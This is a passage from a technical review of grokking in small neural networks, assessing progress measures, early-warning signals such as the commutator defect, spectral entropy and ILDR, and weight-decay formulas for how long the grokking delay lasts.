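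Third, it gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 100 + 30, the right answer is 17, because 130 − 17 = 113, which brings the point back to its start.

One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. When the two cosines are added, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0.008. The other frequencies separate the right answer from the remaining near misses.

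Several tests support this account. Cosines at the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the main network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies from the scores, the network did worse than chance. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%, which means the other components were slightly harmful. These interventions establish that the network's correct answers depend on the key frequencies, which is the causal link a progress measure needs.

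### Restricted and excluded loss

Applying the same interventions to checkpoints from the training run produces two progress measures. For a given answer c, the network's scores for all pairs (a, b) form a 113-by-113 table. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a researcher can delete some waves and calculate the loss from the rest.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the circular method alone would give the right answers. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer its training examples from memory, without the circular method. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so deleting a few hardly affects them.

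In the main run, the two measures divided training into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During memorisation, the network learns its training examples without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it gradually comes to rely on the circular method for those examples. Training loss stays low throughout, so it doesn't reveal the change. By about epoch 9,400 the circular method is in place, but the memorised components still add errors on pairs the network hasn't seen. Weight decay then removes these components during cleanup, and test loss drops.

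The jump thus falls in the cleanup phase, after 8,000 epochs in which the general solution was forming. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the solution was there early by measuring the network's accuracy with only the key frequencies left in. This version generalised before the full network did.

Some of the tracked quantities gave earlier warning than others. The sum of the squared parameters fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. A measure of how few frequencies the network's weight matrices used rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was also dropping.

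### From a smooth curve to a date

Smooth progress before the jump doesn't show that the jump was predictable. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by looking for large components in the finished network, then calculated restricted and excluded loss at earlier epochs. A researcher at epoch 5,000 of a new run has no finished network to examine. Barez and colleagues describe working backwards from the finished mechanism as the usual procedure for progress measures.

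The frequencies also cannot simply be carried over from an earlier run. Nanda and colleagues examined four other seeds, which had the following key frequencies.

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two of these runs share more than one frequency, and the number of frequencies also varies between runs. With 56 distinct frequencies to choose from, there are about 3.8 million possible sets of five.

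A footnote in the same work describes a way around this problem. Instead of deleting a known set of frequencies, a researcher can delete each of the 56 in turn, calculate the excluded loss each time and take the largest value. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curve looks broadly similar. This method needs no information from the end of the run, only the knowledge that networks solve this task with a few frequencies. The objection about hindsight is therefore weaker for a task that someone has already reverse-engineered, but it still applies fully to a new ability whose mechanism is unknown.

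Even if a measure works during training, its rise alone is not enough to predict when the jump will happen. A forecaster also needs to know the level at which the jump occurs and how fast the measure will approach it. In the main run, excluded loss levelled off at about the time test loss dropped, but someone watching it rise at epoch 5,000 would not have known where it would level off.

The sparse parity table shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a forecaster knows that accuracy becomes clearly better than chance when v reaches 100, and has watched v rise from 1 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 0.5. A straight line through these points reaches 100 at t = 49.5. The true time is 0.99, so the forecast is 50 times too late, even though v grows smoothly and both the measure and the threshold are right. If the forecaster also knows the growth law, dv/dt = v², they can plot 1/v instead, which falls in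 a straight line from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 0.5. Extending that line gives the correct time.

Nanda and colleagues had no such law for the transformer. In all five of their seeds, memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. Knowing when a network finished memorising would therefore not have helped predict which seed would grok first.

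Nanda et al. suggest in their introduction that progress measures could help predict sudden changes. In the discussion, they write that their measures were enough to understand grokking on this task, but that they "lack a general notion of criticality" with which to predict when the transition will happen. They leave the timing of emergent behaviour to future theory and practice. They also note that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task, and they call for automated methods and measures that do not depend on the task.

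### Measures that do not need the finished network

*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on small networks, criticises existing measures for not explaining why grokking happens, rather than for failing to predict when it happens. A measure may capture some property of networks that have low weight norms after long training, without any proof that a network needs that property to generalise.

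Their own explanation has two parts. Once the network fits its training data, weight decay pushes the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols inside the network) towards an even arrangement. How much this improves test accuracy, if at all, then depends on how the training examples are distributed over the addition table.

To test the second part, Gu and colleagues kept a block of the table for addition modulo 97 out of the training data and trained on a random 30% of the rest. Test accuracy peaked at 99% with a block of 31 by 31 entries missing, and at 57% with a block of 61 by 61 missing. The larger block also left fewer training examples, about 18% of the whole table, which alone could have lowered accuracy. But a run with 41 complete rows missing had slightly fewer examples, about 17% of the table, and still reached 90%. The shape of the gap therefore seems to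 matter as well as its size. If so, even a perfect measure of the embeddings could not predict how high accuracy will rise, because the same embeddings lead to different results with different training sets.

The measure that Gu and colleagues propose is the main embedding difference, or MED. It is the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers,

MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

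where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and the sum runs once round the circle from 0 back to 0. This requires no Fourier transform and no finished network, only the knowledge that the symbols stand for numbers in a certain order. In runs with moduli of 47, 97, 211 and 379, MED and test loss followed nearly identical curves.

Because MED falls at the same time as the test loss, it is useful for monitoring a network without test data, but it gives no advance warning to a forecaster who already has the test loss. There is also some doubt about what MED measures. The formula doesn't divide by the size of the embeddings, so if weight decay shrinks them all by half, MED halves too, even if their arrangement is unchanged. Embeddings can also be evenly arranged without successive numbers being close together. For example, at frequency 52 in the main network of Nanda and colleagues,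 successive numbers are almost half a turn apart.

MED can also fall without a lasting jump in test accuracy. When Gu and colleagues added more layers to their transformer, MED kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated widely. A warning system based on MED would have indicated steady progress in networks whose performance was unstable.

Definitions of a progress measure have become less demanding. Barak and colleagues described it as a number, calculated from the state of training, that predicts when the network will succeed. Nanda and colleagues asked for a metric that comes before the transition, is causally linked to it and varies more smoothly. Gu and colleagues' formal definition requires only that some rule applied to the measure can tell when the phenomenon is occurring. Test accuracy itself would qualify, since crossing 99% marks the jump. A paper can therefore report a successful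 progress measure under this last definition without any evidence on whether it can forecast the jump.

Gu and colleagues used their theory to predict whether grokking would occur in a new setting. They designed a task for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. Each image combined four smaller pictures, each with a number from 1 to 11, and the network had to give the sum. When trained on a quarter of the 14,641 combinations, the network reached 100% training accuracy after about 100 epochs. Test accuracy stayed between 30% and 40% for about 2,800 epochs and then rose rapidly to 100%. The theory guided the choice of task but did not predict when this rise would happen.

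Other researchers have tried to automate the discovery of hidden changes. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a 2026 method by Kangaslahti and colleagues that tracks how the loss on each example changes during training. It separates these changes according to the directions in which the parameters are moving, then groups examples whose losses follow similar paths. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, at identifiable times, although the overall loss curve showed no sudden change. An earlier method, from Hu and colleagues in 2023, fits a set of general training metrics with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that divides a sequence into a small number of unobserved states. Each switch between states marks a possible transition.

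Both methods avoid the weeks of manual analysis that a reverse-engineered measure requires, and POLCA can find changes that nobody thought to look for. But they locate transitions in a record of training instead of predicting the next one. POLCA can't identify a group of examples that were learned together until their losses have fallen, so its groups, like the key frequencies, are known only after the change.

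## Warning signals that need no knowledge of the solution

A warning signal is a change that researchers can measure before a jump, without knowing what the network will learn. It may come from the training loss, the gradients or the activity of the neurons, so measuring it requires neither the key frequencies nor a finished network. Researchers have proposed at least six such signals for grokking. Most of the evidence comes from recent preprints on small networks, each by one author or one group.

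### Early signs that a network will grok

Notsawo and colleagues take early oscillations in the training loss as a sign of later grokking. They measured these by removing the smooth trend from the first 400 loss values and calculating the energy of what was left. In one of their runs, the network memorised its data before step 300 but did not generalise until about step 7,000, so the signal was available after 6% of the steps it took to generalise.

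The oscillations may arise because the parameters move slowly along the floor of a narrow valley in the loss while bouncing between its steep walls. The main evidence for the signal is that, across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a map of early oscillations resembled a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. The match is imperfect because large learning rates can strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking, though this often shows only later in training.

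Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked instead at how neurons work together. Neurons are synergistic if they carry information jointly that none of them carries alone, and redundant if they carry the same information. For n variables Z₁ to Z_n, the balance between the two is

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)],

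where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two variables are random bits and a third is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three are independent, yet together they determine the third. Here Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, and a negative value means synergy. Three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1, which means redundancy.

Clauw and colleagues trained two-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 97. They sorted each network's 250 hidden neurons into ten groups and searched for the most synergistic combination of groups. Synergy peaked early and the networks grokked with weight decays of 0.1 and 2, but with weight decays of 10 and 50, synergy was lower and they did not grok.

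This comparison is easier than it looks. The learning rate was 0.03, so AdamW's weight decay multiplies every parameter by 1 − 0.03λ at each step, where λ is the weight decay. A weight decay of 10 gives a factor of 0.7, and 50 gives −0.5, which halves every parameter and reverses its sign at every step. Such networks can hardly learn anything, and their training accuracy would probably have identified them. It is harder to predict whether a network that has memorised its training data will generalise later.

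Clauw and colleagues say that the hypothesis needs to be tested with more models and statistical tests. They also write that the phases they identified can be used to anticipate when grokking occurs, but their test compares runs that grok with runs that do not. Neither early oscillations nor early synergy shows when a run will grok.

### Taking two training steps in both orders

The commutator defect measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Each step uses a mini-batch, a small random part of the training data. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ = 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient θ, which pulls the parameter towards 0, and batch B has the gradient θ − 3, which pulls it towards 3. If A comes first, the parameter goes to 0.90 and then to 1.11. If B comes first, it goes to 1.20 and then to 1.08. The results differ by 0.03 because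 the first step changes the gradient used in the second. If each gradient kept its starting value, both orders would end at 1.10.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, divides the difference by the lengths of the two initial steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖).

Here θ_AB is the result with A first, θ_BA is the result with B first, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point. In the example, D = 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 1.5. One measurement takes four gradient calculations and uses only training data. Xu repeats it with several pairs of batches and takes the median.

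Xu interprets D as a measure of the curvature of the loss, but it also depends on the size of the gradients. For small steps, the numerator is proportional to the gradients and the denominator to their square. If the gradients halve and the curvature stays the same, D doubles. Gradients usually shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so part of a rise in D may reflect memorisation. The curvature can shrink at the same time, so the size of this effect is unclear.

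The alarm goes off at the first measurement where D exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level, defined as the median of the first three measurements. Xu tested this rule on six tasks modulo 97, using transformers with about 290,000 parameters. At the main setting, the transformers grokked four of the tasks, in three runs each. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

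The other two tasks, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, although D rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level. This exceeds the tenfold threshold, so both tasks would count as false alarms if D also exceeded 20. D eventually rose more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but its values in the two groups overlapped early in training, when a forecaster would have to tell them apart. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

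The signal also misses some jumps. Xu repeated the experiment at six learning rates, which gave 72 runs on the four tasks that grok. Only 43 had a detectable onset and could enter the analysis of lead times. At high learning rates, D peaked at only about 20 to 60 and rose at about the same time as the network generalised.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a second preprint by the same author, applies the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, the network turns commands into actions, and the defect rose before the jump in 11 of 12 grokking runs. In Dyck, which has only 50 training sequences, the network reads a sequence of brackets and outputs how many are open at each position. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The preprint's list of runs shows an alarm before the jump in all 15, though the text sometimes gives the number as 14. Applying the same rule to new tasks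 is a better test than choosing a new threshold for each one.

The preprint also reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, meaning that none of them grokked. Calculating a false-alarm rate would instead require counting how often the alarm went off in those runs.

Some related signals came before the jump on some tasks and after it on others, so someone monitoring a new task would not know which order to expect. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, the movement of the parameters became less concentrated in a single direction before the jump, but on SCAN it was still becoming more concentrated when the jump happened. One direction in the attention matrices became dominant before the jump in modular arithmetic, but after it on SCAN and Dyck.

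### What happens when the defect is changed

Xu also tried to change the defect directly. In modular arithmetic, this meant shrinking the part of the gradient outside the main directions in which the parameters had moved during an earlier run. Shrinking it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Partial shrinking with randomly chosen directions had little effect.

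That control is weaker than it appears. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of a gradient with 290,000 components, so shrinking everything outside them is nearly the same as shrinking the whole gradient. AdamW largely cancels such a change by adapting its step sizes, so this control would have shown little effect in any case.

Pushing the parameters in the directions that increase the defect did not speed up grokking in modular arithmetic. On Dyck, a single push moved grokking from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, but repeatedly adding small amounts of noise seemed to speed it up.

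The preprint reports a 32% speed-up on SCAN over the fastest unmodified run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500 and the modified one at about step 8,500, a gain of only 11%. The baselines also vary widely. In the main experiment, three seeds with the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, earlier than the modified run. The SCAN result is therefore weak evidence that a larger defect causes earlier grokking, and even a strong causal effect would not be enough to predict when grokking happens.

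### Why the lead-time formula does not give a date

In the SCAN formula from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Δt = 0.149 × t_grok^1.18, the unknown grokking time is on the left-hand side as well as the right, because the lead time is

Δt = t_grok − t_onset.

If the alarm comes early, t_onset is small, so Δt is nearly equal to t_grok. Plotting Δt against t_grok then produces a close fit even when the alarm contains no information.

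A simple check is to replace the defect with an alarm that goes off at step 1,000 in every run. All 11 SCAN runs in the fit grokked after that step, so the alarm always has a positive lead time. Fitting the same kind of formula to its lead times gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, almost the same as for the defect. The alarm would also pass a test based only on whether it came before the jump.

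A constant t_onset also explains the exponent above 1, which the preprint presents as a common property of grokking. The slope of Δt against t_grok on logarithmic axes is then t_grok/(t_grok − t_onset), which is always above 1 and falls towards 1 in long runs.

An exponent above 1 is also the reason why the formula fails in long runs. Setting Δt equal to t_grok gives the limit beyond which the predicted lead time is longer than the run. For SCAN, it is

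t_grok = (1/0.149)^(1/0.18) ≈ 39,000 steps.

The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, well past the limit. The Dyck formula, Δt = 0.239 × t_grok^1.132, reaches its limit, where Δt equals t_grok, at about 51,000 steps. The slowest Dyck run also passed its limit, grokking at step 68,000.

A forecaster knows the onset and wants the grokking time, so the formula has to work in reverse:

t_grok − 0.149 × t_grok^1.18 = t_onset.

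The left-hand side rises to a maximum of about 2,400 when t_grok is near 15,600 and then falls. An onset at step 1,000 therefore has two solutions, a jump at about step 2,600 and one at about step 33,000. The slowest run had its onset at step 3,000, for which there is no solution at all. The preprint's own results show the same ambiguity:

| Task | Onset step | Steps at which runs with this onset grokked |
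|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 1,000 | 1,800; 7,200; 14,500 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 4,000; 16,000 |
| Dyck | 200 | 2,900; 3,700; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck | 1,000 | 1,200; 10,800; 44,000 |

On logarithmic scales, the onset of the defect alone accounts for about 56% of the variation in grokking time among the 11 SCAN runs and 46% among the 15 Dyck runs, far below the 99% and 91% reported for the lead-time formulas. Without the slowest run, the SCAN figure drops to about a third. The learning rate, which the researcher knows before training starts, is a better predictor on SCAN, accounting for about 71% of the variation.

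The lead times also depend heavily on how the jump is defined. The preprint's main analysis requires 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations, while a later part uses the first evaluation at or above 95%. For three Dyck seeds with onsets at step 200, the average lead time is about 4,700 steps under the first definition and 800 under the second. Accuracy can fluctuate around a threshold for a long time before it settles, and this wait makes up most of the longer lead time.

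### Spectral entropy

Another signal is how many directions a network's internal activity varies in. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a different preprint from the weight-norm study by Truong, Doan and colleagues, record the activity just before the final layer for 512 training examples. They calculate the share p_k of its total variance that lies along each of d independent directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

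H̃ = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d.

The entropy is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. Equal variation in m of d directions gives log m / log d. The network had 128 dimensions, so an entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 equally used directions and an entropy of 0.61 to about 19.

Ten one-layer transformers trained on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97 memorised their training data within about 500 steps and grokked at step 14,360 on average. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. In five further seeds, it fell as wave patterns like those in the circular method grew, so researchers can seemingly use entropy to track the solution as it forms without knowing its frequencies.

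The critical threshold of 0.609 that Truong and colleagues propose is the average entropy at the grokking step, where individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They report that every network crossed this threshold before grokking, but a network that grokked at 0.654 while its entropy was still falling had not yet crossed it. The entropy at grokking was also above the threshold in three of the five additional seeds.

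The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which triggers when entropy falls by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. On the addition task, this rule triggered before grokking in all ten runs. The warning is useful but late, because about 93% of the time before the jump has already passed.

To test whether the entropy collapse causes grokking, Truong and colleagues mixed each example's internal activity with 10% of another example's, which kept the entropy from collapsing. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average. When they also rescaled the parameters to match the weight norm of normal runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 2 of 30 networks did not grok. This suggests that the weight norm does not explain the delay, but the rescaling may itself have slowed learning. They acknowledge that mixing activity also changes the gradients.

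### How a 4% error can go with a margin of 6,000 steps

For the time remaining until the jump, Truong and colleagues fit the formula

ΔT = 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

Once the threshold and constants are fixed, this formula uses only current information, unlike the commutator formula. It gives about 13,300 steps at the starting entropy of 0.78 and about 1,800 at 0.66.

They report an R² of 0.54, an average error of 4.1% and a 95% margin of ±6,000 steps. The margin is twice the standard deviation of the formula's errors, which is about 3,000 steps. An R² of 0.54 means that the errors have 46% of the variance of the remaining times, so the remaining times have a standard deviation of about 3,000/√0.46 ≈ 4,400 steps.

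The 4.1%, by contrast, is the error in the predicted total time, calculated one step before the network grokked. By then almost all of that time has passed, and the forecaster knows how much. On a run of 14,360 steps, an error of 4.1% is about 590 steps, when only one step remains. Predicting that the network would grok immediately would give an error of less than 0.01%, or only 1.4% if "one step" means one measurement interval of 200 steps.

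A stated advance warning of 12,370 steps has a similar problem. It is the time from the first forecast within 20% of the right answer to the jump. The opening forecast of 13,300 steps is already that close for any run that groks between about steps 11,100 and 16,600. The forecaster can't tell at the time whether a forecast is within 20%, and later forecasts may fall outside that range.

Truong and colleagues compare entropy with six other predictors, including the weight norm, and entropy does best. They do not include elapsed time, but a fair comparison would include a baseline that always predicts the average grokking time. The published confidence interval for that average implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 4,000 steps, which would be the baseline's typical error. Entropy's errors are about 3,000 steps, so it seems to improve slightly on the baseline.

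They also tested the formula by leaving out one seed at a time and fitting the constants to the other nine. This is better than testing on the data used for the fit, but all ten runs had the same task and settings. The 1,436 measurements also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all the measurements from one run share a single grokking time, which leaves only ten jumps to predict.

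### Other tasks and other networks

The entropy threshold changes with the task. Truong and colleagues trained ten networks on S5, the task of composing permutations of five objects, and the average entropy at grokking was 0.655. When these networks grokked, the addition formula would have predicted about 1,500 more steps. The rule based on a rapid fall also did worse, triggering before the jump in only 5 of the 10 runs. These networks grokked after 4,380 steps on average, which left little time for a rule that needs 1,000 steps of measurements.

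A fall in entropy can also be a false alarm. A network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, memorised its data while its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked at step 1,600.

Truong and colleagues suggest that attention helps a network find wave-like solutions, and that entropy collapse is therefore necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Clauw and colleagues' network had no attention and still grokked addition modulo 97, so attention can't be the whole explanation. Low entropy shows that a network's internal structure has become simple, but that structure may not be the right one.

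### Measures that use labelled test data

A forecaster who has test examples and their correct answers can check whether the network is beginning to sort them properly. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures this with the ratio

ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own class centre).

For modular addition, a class consists of all pairs of numbers with the same answer, and distances are measured between the network's internal representations just before the final layer. The ratio rises as representations within a class move closer together and the classes move apart. Golwala raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold set using a preliminary run and then kept fixed.

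On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before the jump in all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation about 250). The jump itself came at step 5,100 on average (standard deviation about 500), so adding 950 steps to the time of the alarm gives errors about half as large as always predicting step 5,100. Among signals meant to predict when a jump will happen, this is one of the clearer cases of a signal that provides information about an individual run, although the 950-step figure comes from the same eight runs. The preprint's two comparison signals did worse. The sum of the parameter norms fell too late in all eight runs, and a measure of slowly changing gradients was early in three and late in five.

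The 950-step lead does not hold for other tasks. In single runs, the lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for S5, where the alarm came at step 5,400 and the jump at step 20,200. The lead was 1,800 steps for a modulus of 43, 2,600 for 67, 500 for 97 and 800 for 113, although the preprint describes it as growing with the modulus.

Golwala's list of experiments includes no runs designed never to grok, so we can't judge the false-alarm rate. ILDR also requires labelled test examples, so it should be compared with a threshold on test loss, which needs the same data and less calculation. That threshold is a harder baseline to beat than the weight norm and gradient signals.

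*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates the final layer, which turns internal representations into answers, from the rest of the network. One of its measures replaces the final layer with a new one, trained with regularisation on the frozen representations. If the new layer does better on test data, the network already contains useful information that its own final layer isn't using. Another measure, the critical dimension, involves projecting the representations onto random dimensions. It is the smallest number of dimensions that gives at least an even chance that the classes remain separable, and lower values are better.

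Chou and colleagues applied these measures to modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. The representations improved gradually throughout the plateau, but the final layer adapted faster and overfit the training examples. This is encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that something general is changing while test accuracy is flat. However, they present the measures as diagnostic tools and give no alarm threshold or formula for the time left in the plateau.

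Chou and colleagues use the same measures to question Liu and colleagues' well-known case of grokking on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that an unusual training procedure first damages the representations and that the delayed improvement is an artefact of the final layer. Two accuracy curves with the same shape can therefore have different causes, so a signal calibrated on one may fail on the other.

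### How the signals compare

The table includes the signal proposed by Wang and colleagues, who counted false alarms directly in a trial on new seeds. The group or author that proposed each signal also ran the tests listed for it.

| Signal | What it predicts | Tasks | Test beyond the original runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Whether a run will grok | Modular addition, permutations | Comparison across training settings | Possible at high learning rates |
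| Early synergy (Clauw and colleagues) | Whether a run will grok | Modular addition | A few extra settings, no statistical test | No rate given |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | That a jump may follow | Modular arithmetic, SCAN, Dyck | Same alarm rule on new tasks | Two tasks that never grokked passed the tenfold mark |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Time remaining | Modular arithmetic, permutations | One seed left out at a time | Collapse without grokking in a network without attention |
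| ILDR (Golwala) | That a jump is near | Modular arithmetic, permutations | Threshold fixed on a separate seed | No group of non-grokking runs |
| Final-layer and representation measures (Chou and colleagues) | No forecast; diagnosis of the network's state | Modular addition, permutations, sparse parity, digit images | Several tasks and network designs | Not applicable without an alarm rule |
| Spectral diagnostic (Wang and colleagues) | That a jump is near | Modular addition | New seeds | 3 or 11 of 12 non-grokking runs, depending on the threshold |

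## Formulas for the length of the grokking delay

After a network has memorised its training data, weight decay keeps shrinking its parameters. Several researchers have tried to use the rate of shrinkage to derive a formula for the grokking delay, the number of steps between memorisation and generalisation. At the start of the plateau, such a formula could already predict when the network will generalise, whereas most warning signals appear partway through.

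In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues argued that a network's ability to generalise depends on its weight norm. Plotted against that norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the norm is too small and close to zero at larger norms. The test loss is U-shaped and low only in an intermediate range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm well above that range. The training loss is nearly flat there, so the network moves mainly because of weight decay, which slowly reduces the norm until the network generalises. On this account, halving the weight decay should double the delay.

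Most of the quantitative evidence comes from three preprints by one research group, all on small networks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, March 2026) derives a formula for the delay and compares it with training runs. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) calibrates a version of the formula on one set of runs and applies it to others. In the third preprint, from June, Truong and colleagues held the weight norm fixed during training.

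### Deriving the delay

Suppose the network fits its training data so well that the gradient is close to zero. Then only weight decay changes the parameters, and each step multiplies them all by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The squared weight norm V, which is the sum of the squared parameters, then follows

V(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)² V(t).

When ηλ is small, the natural logarithm of V falls by about 2ηλ at each step. If the network generalises once V has fallen from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to a threshold V*, the delay is

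T_grok − T_mem = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2ηλ).

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, V shrinks by 0.2% per step and halves every 347 steps. It takes about 1,150 steps to fall by a factor of 10 and twice as long to fall by a factor of 100.

The shrinking follows from simple algebra, but the derivation assumes, without explaining why, that a network starts to generalise at a particular norm. The threshold V* therefore has to come from experiments. The gradient also can't stay negligible for ever. If it did, weight decay would shrink the parameters to zero and the network would no longer fit its training data. The formula can hold only until the gradient becomes large enough to counteract weight decay.

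### The formula against measured delays

In the March experiments, Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001. They used ten seeds for each of eight weight decays. At four of these weight decays, all ten networks grokked. The measured delays below are approximate because they are worked back from the preprint's average delays, which are adjusted for weight decay and norm.

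| Weight decay | ln(V_mem / V_final) | Delay from the formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,190 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 990 |

The formula is within about 20% at every setting, with no fitted constant. But V_final is the norm after the network has grokked, so nobody could have calculated these delays in advance. The logarithm also varies little down the table, and nearly all of the agreement comes from dividing by the weight decay. (The preprint's own formula has ηλ in place of 2ηλ and leaves a constant factor open. Taken literally, it would double the predicted delays.)

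Other tests in the same preprint were less favourable. When the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6, but the delay calculated from the norms fell only by a factor of 1.7. The calculated and actual delays are still strongly correlated across the 49 runs (0.91), because correlation does not depend on the size of the change. For multiplication modulo 97 instead of addition, the delay after memorisation was about 3.5 times as long. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the higher norm at memorisation, but the higher norm raises the logarithm by only about a fifth.

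The effect of the learning rate differed between the preprints. Under the formula, dividing the learning rate by 20 should make the delay 20 times longer. In the March experiments, this change lengthened the average grokking time about 120-fold, from 840 steps to 100,350. Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to grokking time against 1/η, with an R² of 0.92, but that line gives a negative time at the highest learning rate. In the May experiments, the same change raised the median grokking time by a factor of 21, from 1,700 steps to 35,600. One difference is that the March networks were trained on 512 examples per step and the May networks on the whole training set.

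### Settings in which the networks did not grok

None of the 20 March networks with weight decays of 0.01 or 0.001 grokked, most likely because the runs lasted only 15,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.01 and a logarithm of about 2, the formula gives a delay of 100,000 steps. The norm was also falling roughly as expected. V fell from 14,686 to 11,877 by the end of the run, and weight decay alone would have brought it to about 10,900. Truong and colleagues instead conclude that weak weight decay leaves no gap between the norm at memorisation and the final norm, and so nothing to drive the change.

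Strong weight decay caused a different problem. At a weight decay of 2, only three of the ten networks grokked, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did. Weight decay kept the norm low from the start, so V was about 600 both at memorisation and at the end. The formula therefore gives a delay of zero, which is far too short for the three networks that grokked. This limit varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues' networks and the transformers in the May preprint both grokked in about 1,500 steps with a weight decay of 2.

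Truong and colleagues proved their bounds on the delay for plain gradient descent. With a weight decay of 1, however, that method failed to grok in all five runs, because the weight decay shrank the parameters to almost zero before the network had memorised anything. AdamW grokked every time with the same settings. The evidence for the bounds therefore comes from a different training method than the one they were proved for.

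### A correction for AdamW

Plain gradient descent and AdamW scale small gradients differently. In the May experiments, the gradient at memorisation had a length of about 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would move the parameters by 0.00005 per step, compared with about 0.1 from weight decay, so ignoring the gradient would be reasonable. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can move a parameter by an amount close to the learning rate. These movements partly oppose the weight decay, so the norm falls more slowly and levels off above zero.

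Truong and colleagues measure a correction factor κ, the observed rate at which ln V falls divided by the theoretical rate 2ηλ. Across 39 runs with one-layer transformers, the median κ was 0.24, so ln V fell at about a quarter of the theoretical rate. κ was 0.21 for a network without attention, and 0.37 and 0.175 for two designs of two-layer transformer. Nobody has derived these values from AdamW's settings.

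The factor also depends on how researchers fit the curve. The May preprint fits a straight line to ln V, which underestimates the early rate because the curve flattens. The March preprint fits a curve that levels off at a floor, and the rate from that fit corresponds to a factor of about 0.7. A forecaster would have to use the same fitting method throughout.

With the calibrated constants, the formula becomes

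T_grok − T_mem = ln(V_mem / 2,501) / (2 × 0.252 × ηλ).

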